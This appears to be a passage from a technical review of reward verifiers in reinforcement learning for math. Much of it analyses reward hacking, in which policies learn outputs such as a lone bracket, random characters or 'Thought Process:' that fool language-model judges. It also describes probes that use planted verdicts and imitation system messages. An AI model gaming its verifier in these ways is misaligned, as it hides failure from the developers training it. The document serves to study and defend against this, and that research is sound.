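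A policy can learn to write answers in a form the verifier accepts only if it sometimes does so already. It can learn to box its answers because it already boxes some of them. It is much less likely to write $C_n^4$ by chance when the natural answer is a product of four factors. Egashira and colleagues also found that learning stalled when false negatives covered a whole domain of problems. A fallback should help most in these cases, where the policy has no rewarded answer to learn from.

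Verifier accuracy still matters, even though the gains are small. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Math-Verify's accuracy on ordinary mathematics is already well above 92%, so there is less left to gain.

### Qwen models and leaked benchmarks

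The TinyV and hybrid-verifier runs both trained Qwen models, as did 44 of the 46 policy-training studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed. This reliance on Qwen is a serious weakness, because Qwen models can improve even when their rewards contain no information.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct rewards. Only 7.7 points of the improvement therefore depended on having a verifier, which leaves little room for differences between two good verifiers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse.

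Contamination is one possible explanation. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that many of the problems were in Qwen's training data. Gupta and Joshi describe two competing explanations, one based on how GRPO limits the size of its updates and the other on the strength of the model. They consider the question open.

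With contamination, a gain could come from recalling known problems more reliably rather than from learning to solve new ones. HardVerify-Math has the same weakness, because half of its problems come from MATH and Olympiad Bench. Contamination doesn't obviously favour the hybrid, though, since both policies in each comparison start from the same model. A convincing test would compare the two verifiers on several model families, with several seeds each, using problems written after the models' training data was collected.

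### The theory of random errors

Some of the theory suggests that the gains should be small. It concerns random errors, which depend only on whether an answer is correct. Correct and wrong answers share the baseline ρ⁺, which drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. This leaves the signal from a perfect verifier multiplied by J, the reward gap 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ defined earlier.

In *Rate or Fate?*, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Rad and colleagues (2026) worked out how J affects training. When J is positive, the policy learns at a speed proportional to J. When J is zero, it drifts, and when J is negative, it gets worse. If J is positive, the policy eventually reaches the same level as one trained with perfect rewards, unless training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the policy settles at a level that depends on J, so extra training doesn't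 close the gap.

In the worked example, J was 0.94 for the rules alone and about 0.957 with the fallback. By this theory, the fallback makes learning about 1.8% faster, so a hybrid would need about 491 steps to get as far as the rules alone do in 500. A fallback that adds 25.7% to training time, or even 6%, would take more time than it saves.

Yet the DeepSeek fallback, on which the example is based, improved scores by 2.3 points. Huang and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the theory predicts that the run with rules alone would eventually catch up. Perhaps the runs ended too early, or the gain is partly noise. The errors also probably weren't random. An average false-negative rate of 6% can mean that the checker rejects 6% of the correct answers to every problem, or that it rejects all of them on 6% of problems. In the second case, J is zero for those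 problems, and the policy won't learn from them however long it trains. A fallback that accepts some of the correct answers to those problems can let the policy learn from them.

The theory also needs a correction for standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. For a large group, the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. The worked example's error rates give these values.

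| Share of rollouts correct | Perfect verifier | Rules alone | Rules with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| 30% | 2.18 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.22 | 3.08 |

The fallback strengthens the signal when half of the rollouts are correct, but weakens it when only a tenth are. On hard problems, its false positives add enough variation to the rewards to outweigh the larger J. J therefore overstates this fallback's benefit on these problems, where recovered answers are most valuable.

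The type of error affects training even when J is the same. Rad and colleagues tested their theory on code generation, where training with a perfect verifier led to a score of 20.8. With J fixed at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. A fallback reduces false negatives but adds false positives, so it could make training worse even if it raises J slightly.

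### Tolerable noise and lasting harm

Experiments that deliberately add errors seem to give conflicting results about how much harm the errors do. Gupta and Joshi describe several of these experiments and attribute most of the conflict to differences in the kind of error added.

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so the policy was rewarded for wrong answers on those questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, where J is zero, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4, so whether training succeeds seems to depend on the model as well as the noise.

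Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* that moderate noise is harmless. When they reversed every reward in up to 15% of groups, the best validation score stayed within 2 points of the clean run. But reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The likely reason is that in many groups the answers are all right or all wrong. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the noise reverses every reward, the rewards are still equal and the policy learns nothing from them. If each reward instead has a 10% chance of being reversed, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight wrong answers is rewarded.

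When verifier errors cluster so that they affect a whole group, they may do less damage than the same number scattered over many groups, because they more often leave the policy without a signal than give it a false one. Even so, the title's claim is too strong for a small model verifier. In the same work, training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier led to a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

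Random errors can also lower scores far more. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, scores fell by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model but without the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test, so their set-up may explain some of the loss.

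In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with mistakes that the model itself tends to make. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. The trained models also became less likely than the untrained one to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless group these errors with those that behave much like noise, because they lower accuracy gradually instead of causing a collapse.

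When Zhu and Kang collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as bad labels, 16.4% were actually correct. They had been rejected because the stored answers were incomplete or the equivalence checks had failed. Xin writes that, according to Zhu and Kang, such false negatives explain earlier claims that models can learn from entirely wrong labels, because some of those labels were right.

Falling back on a language model can't repair a wrong reference answer. If the policy's answer matches the wrong reference, the symbolic checker accepts it without calling the language model. If the policy answers correctly, the checker passes the answer to the language model, which compares it with the same wrong reference and should reject it. Only rechecking the labels worked for Zhu and Kang.

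## How policies learn outputs that the model verifier wrongly accepts

A model verifier's false positives depend on what the policy writes, unlike random errors and wrong reference answers, which stay the same however the policy changes. If some feature of an output makes the verifier accept it whether or not it is correct, the policy can learn to produce that feature, which researchers call a trigger.

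### The feedback loop

A hybrid verifier can teach a policy a trigger in five steps:

1. The policy fails on a hard problem, and one of its eight rollouts happens to end in something that isn't an answer, such as a stray bracket inside the box.
2. The symbolic checker compares the bracket with the reference answer and rejects it.
3. The fallback reads the bracket and wrongly judges it equivalent.
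4. The other seven rollouts are wrong and earn nothing, so the rollout with the bracket gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.
5. The update makes that rollout's text more likely, so brackets appear more often in later groups.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout, so an update that reinforces the trigger also reinforces everything else in the rollout. Over many groups, the effects of those other features largely cancel because they appear in both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. The trigger's effect builds up because rollouts that contain it are rewarded more often.

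Most triggers don't work every time. The table shows the advantage of one rollout that contains a trigger when the other seven are ordinary attempts. The last column gives the acceptance rate above which GRPO makes the trigger more common on average.

| Ordinary rollouts rewarded, out of 7 | Advantage if the fallback accepts the trigger | Advantage if it rejects the trigger | Acceptance rate needed |
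|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | 0 | Any above 0% |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.38 | 18% |
| 2 | +1.29 | −0.58 | 31% |
| 4 | +0.77 | −1.00 | 56% |
| 6 | +0.38 | −1.73 | 82% |
| 7 | 0 | −2.65 | Never reinforced |

On a problem that the policy never solves, a trigger that the fallback rejects is not penalized, because all eight rewards are zero and the group has no effect. Even a trigger that works one time in twenty therefore becomes more common on such problems. On a problem that the policy usually solves, the same trigger fails too often to earn as much reward as a real attempt. In Xu and colleagues' runs on difficult problems, 35% of groups contained no correct rollout early in training, which would give a trigger many opportunities to become more common.

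The trigger can also become more effective as it spreads. Once several rollouts in a group contain it, GRPO compares them and favours the version that the fallback accepts most often. If the fallback accepts all eight rollouts, every advantage is zero, and the policy gets no gradient towards solving problems again. By then, the policy may have become worse at solving them, because its real attempts at hard problems mostly failed and got negative advantages in groups with accepted triggers.

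### Why the symbolic checker doesn't prevent this

In step 2, the checker correctly rejected a wrong answer, but a hybrid verifier passes rejected answers to the fallback. The rules' near-perfect precision applies only to answers they accept, so it doesn't prevent the fallback from accepting a trigger. If every output of a policy is a trigger, the hybrid behaves exactly like the fallback on its own.

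The hybrid verifier's high precision on ordinary answers, which comes mostly from Math-Verify, doesn't protect against triggers either. Precision falls as the policy replaces correct answers with triggers, because most acceptances then come from the fallback model.

Running the rules first helps indirectly. It rewards real attempts more reliably, so a trigger needs a higher acceptance rate to compete. This benefit disappears on problems the policy can't solve, where the rules have no correct answers to accept and triggers spread most easily.

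Skipping the language-model check when a response has no boxed answer would block outputs that never attempt one. But a policy that already boxes its answers can put the text that the model wrongly accepts inside the box.

### A verifier that tested well and trained badly

The clearest case of a policy learning outputs that a hybrid verifier wrongly accepts involves R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned to be a better fallback. In static tests, it had higher recall and precision than its base model on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

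They then placed it after Math-Verify and trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR. To check the rewards, they had GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The oracle reward is the average of GPT-4o's verdicts, and the training reward is the average reward the policy receives from its own verifier. If the training reward rises and the oracle reward doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the verifier.

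The two rewards stayed close for about 450 steps. The training reward then rose sharply, but the oracle reward did not. Towards the end of the run, the oracle reward fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with either a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or a long string of random characters.

Huang and colleagues also saw the two rewards diverge on two other training sets. The table compares the test scores with those from rules alone and from a hybrid that uses general-verifier, which the policy did not exploit. The first two rows are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

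| Training set | Before training | Rules alone | With general-verifier | With R1-Distill-Verifier | Rewards diverged at about step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | 200 |

The DeepScaleR score of 55.6 is slightly better than the score with rules alone because it comes from the best checkpoint of the run. A developer who kept training until the end would get a ruined model, so best-checkpoint scores are a poor way to compare the safety of verifiers.

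The harm is clearer on Skywork-OR1, where even the best checkpoint scored 3.2 points lower than with rules alone. The rules-only run could keep improving for all 700 steps, while the hacked run probably had little useful training after step 400. On WebInstruct-Verified, the gap between the two rewards reached about 0.2 soon after step 200, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond stopped improving and then fell. The reported 35.9% is one question out of 198 below the untrained policy's score, so training produced no measurable gain on that test.

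The rewards diverged earlier on the sets where Math-Verify has lower recall. When recall is lower, more of the reward depends on the fallback, which could speed up the loop. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since there was only one run per set, or an effect of harder problems.

The static test could not have predicted any of this, because its answers all came from a 32-billion-parameter model's attempts to solve the problems, which would not normally produce a lone bracket as an answer.

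### How the verifier reached the wrong verdicts

Because R1-Distill-Verifier writes out its reasoning, Huang and colleagues could print examples of its errors. In one, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, and the reference answer was 0.3. The policy answered with a bracket. The verifier treated the bracket as a set whose single element was 0.3, although that number appeared only in the reference answer. It then equated a one-element set with its element, using {5} and 5 as an example, and accepted the answer.

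The verifier first completed the policy's answer by copying the reference answer into it. It then relied on a rule that is false in standard mathematics, where {5} and 5 are different objects, and it checked for exceptions to the rule but found none. The instruction to compare the answers step by step did not help, because every later step started from an answer that the policy had not given.

Qwen2.5-7B scores 88% on a set of grade-school problems before any training, so it could almost certainly add these three fractions. A trigger spreads most easily on problems that the policy can't solve, but the policy doesn't learn a separate behaviour for each problem, so by the time of this example it was using the bracket on an easy sum as well.

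Random characters fooled the verifier in a different way. In the printed example, the reference answer is 2039191 and the policy's answer is a string of letters, digits and punctuation. The verifier copied the string into its reasoning, then declared the two answers equivalent without comparing them. It may have failed to do the comparison because the string was unlike the ordinary answers it was fine-tuned on.

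### A much larger judge with no symbolic checker

A similar collapse can occur when a language model judges every response and no rules run first. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began the work reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after a run of this kind failed unexpectedly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a general question-and-answer dataset, and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times the size, as the judge.

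During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. After training, Zhao and colleagues gave it 5,000 new questions, and 94.26% of its responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". Another 3% were the sentence "Let's solve this problem step by step." These two openers and 11 similar ones made up more than 99% of the responses. None of them contained an answer, yet the judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

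Besides lacking the rules, this run differs from Huang and colleagues' in its training setup. Zhao and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older and simpler training algorithm than GRPO, with normalised rewards and four rollouts per question. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they also included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy still drifted a long way, so a small penalty is not a reliable defence.

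A symbolic checker alone would not have prevented the collapse, because it would have rejected "Thought Process:" and sent it to the same judge. Extracting the final answer first would have blocked this output, which contains no final answer. The run does not show whether the policy would then have found a trigger that fits inside a box, as the policy in Huang and colleagues' run did.

The two cases show that a policy can exploit a fine-tuned verifier with 1.5 billion parameters or a general one with 72 billion, and that it can do so whether the verifier reads an extracted answer or a whole response. But with only one run of each kind, we can't tell how much the verifier's size, fine-tuning or input changes the risk.

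### Controlled tests with planted triggers

In ordinary training runs, nobody knows in advance which triggers exist or how often the verifier accepts them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, removed this uncertainty by planting errors in a perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always compute the true reward. Training ran for 500 steps using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four rollouts per problem. With a perfect verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to about 90%.

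They describe three ways in which an imperfect verifier can change the result. In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly but ends near the same level. In a plateau, it levels off too low. In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table shows the percentage of new problems that the trained policies answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
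|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | – |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

The two keywords trigger the same error, but "python" does far more damage because the policies that used it also adopted a way of answering that was bad at arithmetic. They wrote a short program, invented its output and gave the invented number as the answer. With "Certainly", the policies opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly.

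To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger *t* as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that output $y_i$ would have under a perfect verifier. The value is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group, and negative if they tend to be worse.

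They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The table shows four of the runs.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

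Wrongly accepted phrases that accompany correct work spread even if they are less common at the start, and training reaches a plateau because the policy earns the full reward without solving every problem. Phrases that accompany poor work cause a collapse if they are common at the start. With "reason step by", for example, the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. If such a phrase is less common, it can disappear before it does any harm, because ordinary correct answers spread faster.

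Gupta and Joshi write that the damage follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but don't multiply them, and the four runs above don't fit a product well. The product is about −0.008 for "let me verify", where training was nearly perfect, and about −0.017 for "reason step by", where training collapsed completely. Between the two phrases with positive products, tripling the product lowered the final reward only from 0.72 to 0.68. The sign of the conditional advantage and the starting frequency both matter, but their effect seems closer to a threshold than a gradual change.

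### How reliable a trigger has to be

The planted triggers worked every time, which is unrealistic for a language-model verifier, so Egashira and colleagues also tested triggers that worked only some of the time. When "python" earned a reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen policy started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the trigger, and training was almost normal.

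Comparing rewards explains the last result better than Gupta and Joshi's claim that the trigger's conditional advantage is too low. A trigger that the verifier accepts half the time earns more than a real attempt while the policy solves a fifth of the problems, but less once the policy solves more than half, and these policies could learn to solve about 90%. A trigger accepted 80% of the time earns more than a real attempt for longer, which fits the late recovery. Conditional advantage can't be the reason, because it is calculated with a perfect verifier and doesn't depend on how often the imperfect one accepts the trigger.

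Decimal arithmetic may therefore make unreliable triggers seem safer than they are, because competition mathematics is much harder to master. In Huang and colleagues' run with xVerify-3B-Ia as the fallback, which showed no hacking, the oracle reward was only 0.55 after 550 steps. Many groups must have contained few or no correct rollouts then, and a trigger can spread in such groups even with a low acceptance rate.

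The rules in a symbolic checker can also act as triggers. The SymPy design that Xin audited accepts answers within one part in 10,000 of the reference. When Egashira and colleagues added the same tolerance to a verifier for an instruction-tuned Qwen model, training plateaued, and with looser tolerances it collapsed. Their task uses only decimals, where near misses are common, so the effect should be much weaker on problems with short exact answers.

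Whether a trigger affects training also depends on the policy. The instruction-tuned model never produced the word "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined both base models had no effect on it.

### How a rare trigger can take over a long run

The lone bracket came to dominate the policy's answers in Huang and colleagues' run, although it should have been harmless by the pattern in the three-word phrases. An answer consisting of a bracket is always wrong, so its conditional advantage is negative, or zero in a group with no correct answers. It must also have been very rare at first.

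Part of the explanation is that Egashira and colleagues didn't test very rare triggers. They chose only phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the initial outputs, so even the rare ones appeared about once in every 20 outputs. We can't infer much from their results about an output that appears once in 100,000.

A policy is also more likely to find a wrongly accepted output when training samples more rollouts. Egashira and colleagues sampled 256 rollouts per step, or 128,000 over a whole run. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 per step, or about 3.7 million by step 450. An output with a constant probability of one in 100,000 would appear about once in the smaller run and about 37 times in the larger one. A trigger was also more likely to survive in the larger run because many of the problems remained unsolved.

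This may also explain why the hacking seemed to appear suddenly. Suppose a trigger starts at one output in a million and becomes 5% more common at every step. It would take about 190 steps to reach 1% of outputs, where it would barely affect the average reward, but only about 80 more to reach half of them. The growth rate is invented, and real growth would vary from step to step, but a behaviour that spreads in proportion to how common it already is will look sudden on a graph of average reward. A trigger could therefore already have been spreading at step 400, even though the training reward and the oracle reward agreed closely.

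### Why the policy didn't exploit the untrained verifier

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model from which R1-Distill-Verifier was made, produced the best average score on DeepScaleR and showed no sign of hacking. But when Huang and colleagues tested verifiers with artificial triggers, it was still fooled by isolated symbols 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. It accepted random characters 20.8% of the time, about twice as often as the fine-tuned version did.

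Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the untrained verifier. This is hard to believe as it stands, because the same policy, trained on the same problems, learned to exploit the fine-tuned version by writing a single bracket, which takes no mathematical skill. The explanation could still be right if the outputs that the untrained verifier wrongly accepts are mainly ones the policy is very unlikely to produce, but that is less plausible because the verifier often accepts isolated symbols.

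The prompts are another possible cause. Unlike the untrained verifier, the fine-tuned one saw the question and had no instruction to reject nonsense. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, judges often accepted empty responses even when told to reject unclear or incomplete ones, but they accepted far fewer on mathematics problems when the question was removed. That suggests the question matters more than the instruction. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the problem itself and then compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's. In the printed bracket example, however, the verifier took the missing number from the reference answer, which both prompts include.

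Fine-tuning may also have made the verifier more likely to accept answers in general, since it accepted many more correct ones afterwards. The untrained model's tendency to reject correct answers could have partly protected it, at least against the particular triggers that the policy produced.

The two verifiers could also differ much more than their averages suggest. The test chose at random from several symbols, but a policy needs only one that works. If the fine-tuned verifier accepts an opening bracket nearly every time and rejects most other symbols, its average could still be about 30%. The untrained verifier might accept every symbol about a quarter of the time, which would leave the policy without a symbol it could rely on. Huang and colleagues don't report acceptance rates for each symbol, so this is a guess.

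Finally, the untrained verifier may have escaped exploitation by luck. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on MATH ten times against the same judge, and only five of the runs collapsed. If the untrained verifier carried a similar risk, a single run would avoid collapse half the time. The evidence about the fine-tuned verifier is stronger because the policy exploited it on all three training sets and never exploited general-verifier on them.

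Training several times with the untrained verifier and the longer prompt would distinguish between most of these explanations. If the policy then learned to exploit the verifier, the prompt would be the likely cause. Without these runs, the clean run is weak evidence that general models are safer fallbacks than fine-tuned ones.

### Exploitability and error rates

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey concludes that training outcomes depend more on whether the policy can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. They call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

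Huang and colleagues' hybrids had almost the same precision on ordinary answers whether the fallback was the untrained or the fine-tuned verifier, but only the fine-tuned one led to hacking. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered performance by 3 to 6 points, while accepting wrong answers that contained a single keyword lowered it by more than 80. The survey also describes *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), in which Zhang trained a policy on programming problems with tests that accepted some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and they didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

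The damage from a verifier's errors depends partly on what the policy learns by exploiting them. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the true value with one that accepted near misses on only one side. The one-sided verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, and the policies learned to exploit both until nearly every wrong answer earned a reward. Yet the one-sided verifier produced worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

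Error rates also matter more than the survey's wording suggests, but developers have been measuring them on the wrong outputs. The average error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to hacking, which depends heavily on how often the verifier accepts the trigger itself. Training collapsed completely at a 100% acceptance rate for the trigger but was nearly normal at 50%.

The definition of exploitability is also hard to apply before training, because an error counts as exploitable if the policy learns to trigger it and can otherwise be dismissed as one the policy couldn't reach. Gupta and Joshi write that a policy too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it, and cite Huang and colleagues, who offer this only as a hypothesis about the untrained verifier. Tests with artificial triggers don't reliably predict which verifiers will be exploited either. General-verifier accepted random characters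 more often than R1-Distill-Verifier did, but only R1-Distill-Verifier was exploited.

Whether a bias appears exploitable can also depend on the length of the training run. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wang and colleagues (2026) that planted eight biases in judges that score responses against a list of criteria. Policies began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A run of 300 steps could have made some of the six look harmless.

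By the survey's own account, its evidence is narrow. It relies on Qwen models, and several central results rest on one seed or one pairing of a policy with a judge. No theory yet predicts how a policy finds an exploitable error or how the error spreads under GRPO. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on fixed outputs underestimate how many exploitable false positives a policy will produce, but note that nobody has measured this directly during training.

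## Testing, hardening and auditing the model verifier

Ordinary test answers rarely contain nonsense, so to measure how often a fallback accepts it, a developer has to write nonsense answers and run the verifier on them before training starts.

### A probe with meaningless answers

Huang and colleagues built a probe from 471 DeepScaleR problems and 13 categories of answers that contain no solution. Two categories, isolated symbols and random characters, are nonsense. Several contain little more than approval: simple words of agreement, repeated words, and text in another language, in look-alike Unicode characters, in LaTeX or in HTML and Markdown. Others claim at more length that the answer is correct, in an opening phrase or a supposed explanation. The last three target the verifier with instructions, planted verdicts and imitation system messages.

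For each problem, they picked one answer at random from every category, so each verifier judged 6,123 wrong answers. The table shows the percentage that some of the verifiers accepted.

| Verifier | Average | Worst category |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 18.8% | 35.0% (opening phrases) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.3% | 25.5% (supposed explanations) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0% | 37.8% (supposed explanations) |
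| general-verifier | 7.7% | 28.5% (supposed explanations) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 11.5% (HTML and Markdown) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 10.0% (imitation system messages) |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.4% | 1.1% (supposed explanations) |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.1% | 0.4% (supposed explanations) |

The worst category matters more than the average, because a policy can exploit the verifier with just one kind of wrong answer that it accepts. Qwen2.5-72B had an average false-positive rate of 1.2%, but it accepted one in ten imitation system messages.

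R1-Distill-Verifier has the highest average in the table, and it is the only one of these verifiers that a policy learned to exploit in Huang and colleagues' training runs. This gives the probe only a little support, because those runs used four of the verifiers as fallbacks, and the exploited one had a one in four chance of ranking highest among them by luck. The ranking also changes if we count only symbols and random characters, the two kinds of answer that the policy learned to write. The untrained model that R1-Distill-Verifier came from accepted slightly more of those on average.

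The probe may also underestimate how well planted verdicts work, because some of them use the wording specified in general-verifier's standard prompt, whereas Huang and colleagues' prompts specify a boxed digit. A developer who repeats the probe should plant verdicts in the format their own code searches for, since a verifier that copies one into its reply could trigger a reward directly.

### Larger verifiers and the question in the prompt

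Larger models in the probe mostly accepted less nonsense. The acceptance rate fell from 6.2% with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.2% with 72 billion for the general Qwen2.5 models, and from 12.3% to 1.8% with 32 billion for the distilled DeepSeek models. There were exceptions. The smallest model, xVerify-0.5B-I, did best, and Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of the supposed explanations while the 14-billion and 72-billion versions accepted none. Specialising in mathematics seems to make models accept more wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted ten times as many as the general model of the same size.

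Zhao and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they gave judges ten trivial responses, such as punctuation marks and phrases that introduce a solution. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them on average and Qwen2.5-7B only 12.6%. The prompt probably explains most of the conflict. Huang and colleagues usually withhold the question from untrained models, and Zhao and colleagues normally include it. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, their results on the MATH benchmark came close to those of the probe:

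| Judge | Huang and colleagues' probe | Zhao and colleagues, with the question | Zhao and colleagues, without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 78.7% | 2.8% |

The larger model was much easier to fool than the smaller one when the prompt included the question, but safer when it didn't. The effect of model size therefore depends on the prompt, so a developer needs to test the verifier with the exact prompt that training will use.

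Withholding the question is only a partial defence. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 50.1% of the trivial responses on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions. A fallback also needs the question to judge many answers that are written in words or include units. xVerify seems to avoid this trade-off on mathematics, since Huang and colleagues give trained verifiers the question.

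### Why verifiers that give only a verdict resist nonsense

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's advantage. First, a generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the policy's answer can influence that reasoning, whereas a discriminative verifier gives its verdict without writing any. Second, training on answers labeled correct or wrong teaches a model to ignore features that don't separate the two, while a model trained to write long text can pick up irrelevant cues.

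The second explanation has better support. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, Qwen2.5-72B also had to reply with a single word, and it still accepted two-thirds of the trivial responses. A short reply is therefore not enough. Training made a large difference even when the form of the reply stayed the same. Su and colleagues had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160,000 labelled responses to make a verifier called Multi-sub RM, which accepted 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. (The two had different prompts, which may account for some of the difference.)

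Reasoning seems to add some risk, at least for smaller models. When Zhao and colleagues asked for reasoning first and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, but Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. Separating the two explanations would require fine-tuning one model on the same labels with and without reasoning. Running the probe on TinyV and TinyV-Think, the two versions of Xu and colleagues' verifier, would come close to this.

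### A training run with xVerify as the fallback

A verifier can pass a probe and still fail in training, so Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia behind Math-Verify. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and problems from DeepScaleR, as in the run where the policy learned to exploit R1-Distill-Verifier. The last column gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, averaged over 32 attempts.

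| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Gap | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 | 6.9% |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 | 15.2% |
| 350 | 0.5338 | 0.5303 | 0.0035 | 17.2% |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 | 19.3% |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 | 21.7% |

In the xVerify run, the gap between the two rewards stayed below 0.004 and didn't grow. With R1-Distill-Verifier, the rewards had separated at about step 450. The xVerify run's final AIME score is also slightly above 20.4%, the best score among the other DeepScaleR runs. This is weak evidence about the policy as a whole, because Huang and colleagues report only this one benchmark for the xVerify run and averages over six benchmarks for the others.

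A verifier can make many errors and still show a small gap between training reward and oracle reward, because each false positive raises the training reward by the same amount that each false negative lowers it. In the static test on DeepScaleR, this hybrid rejected 2.3% of correct answers. If that rate held at step 550, false negatives would have lowered the training reward by about 0.013. For the training reward to be 0.003 above the oracle reward, the hybrid would then have had to accept wrong answers amounting to about 1.6% of all outputs, or 3.5% of the wrong ones. The true figure is probably lower, since policies learn to write answers in forms that the checker accepts, but we can't determine it from the gap alone.

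Huang and colleagues conclude that developers who need a model verifier should prefer a discriminative one. This is reasonable advice, but the training evidence for it is a single run with one policy and one verifier. The policy also didn't exploit two generative verifiers, general-verifier and the untrained DeepSeek model. xVerify could also have weaknesses that the probe doesn't cover. It rejects nonsense very well but accepted about 5% of the wrong mathematics answers in Li and colleagues' harder benchmark, and a stronger policy might learn which plausible wrong answers get through.

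### Fuzzing a verifier before training

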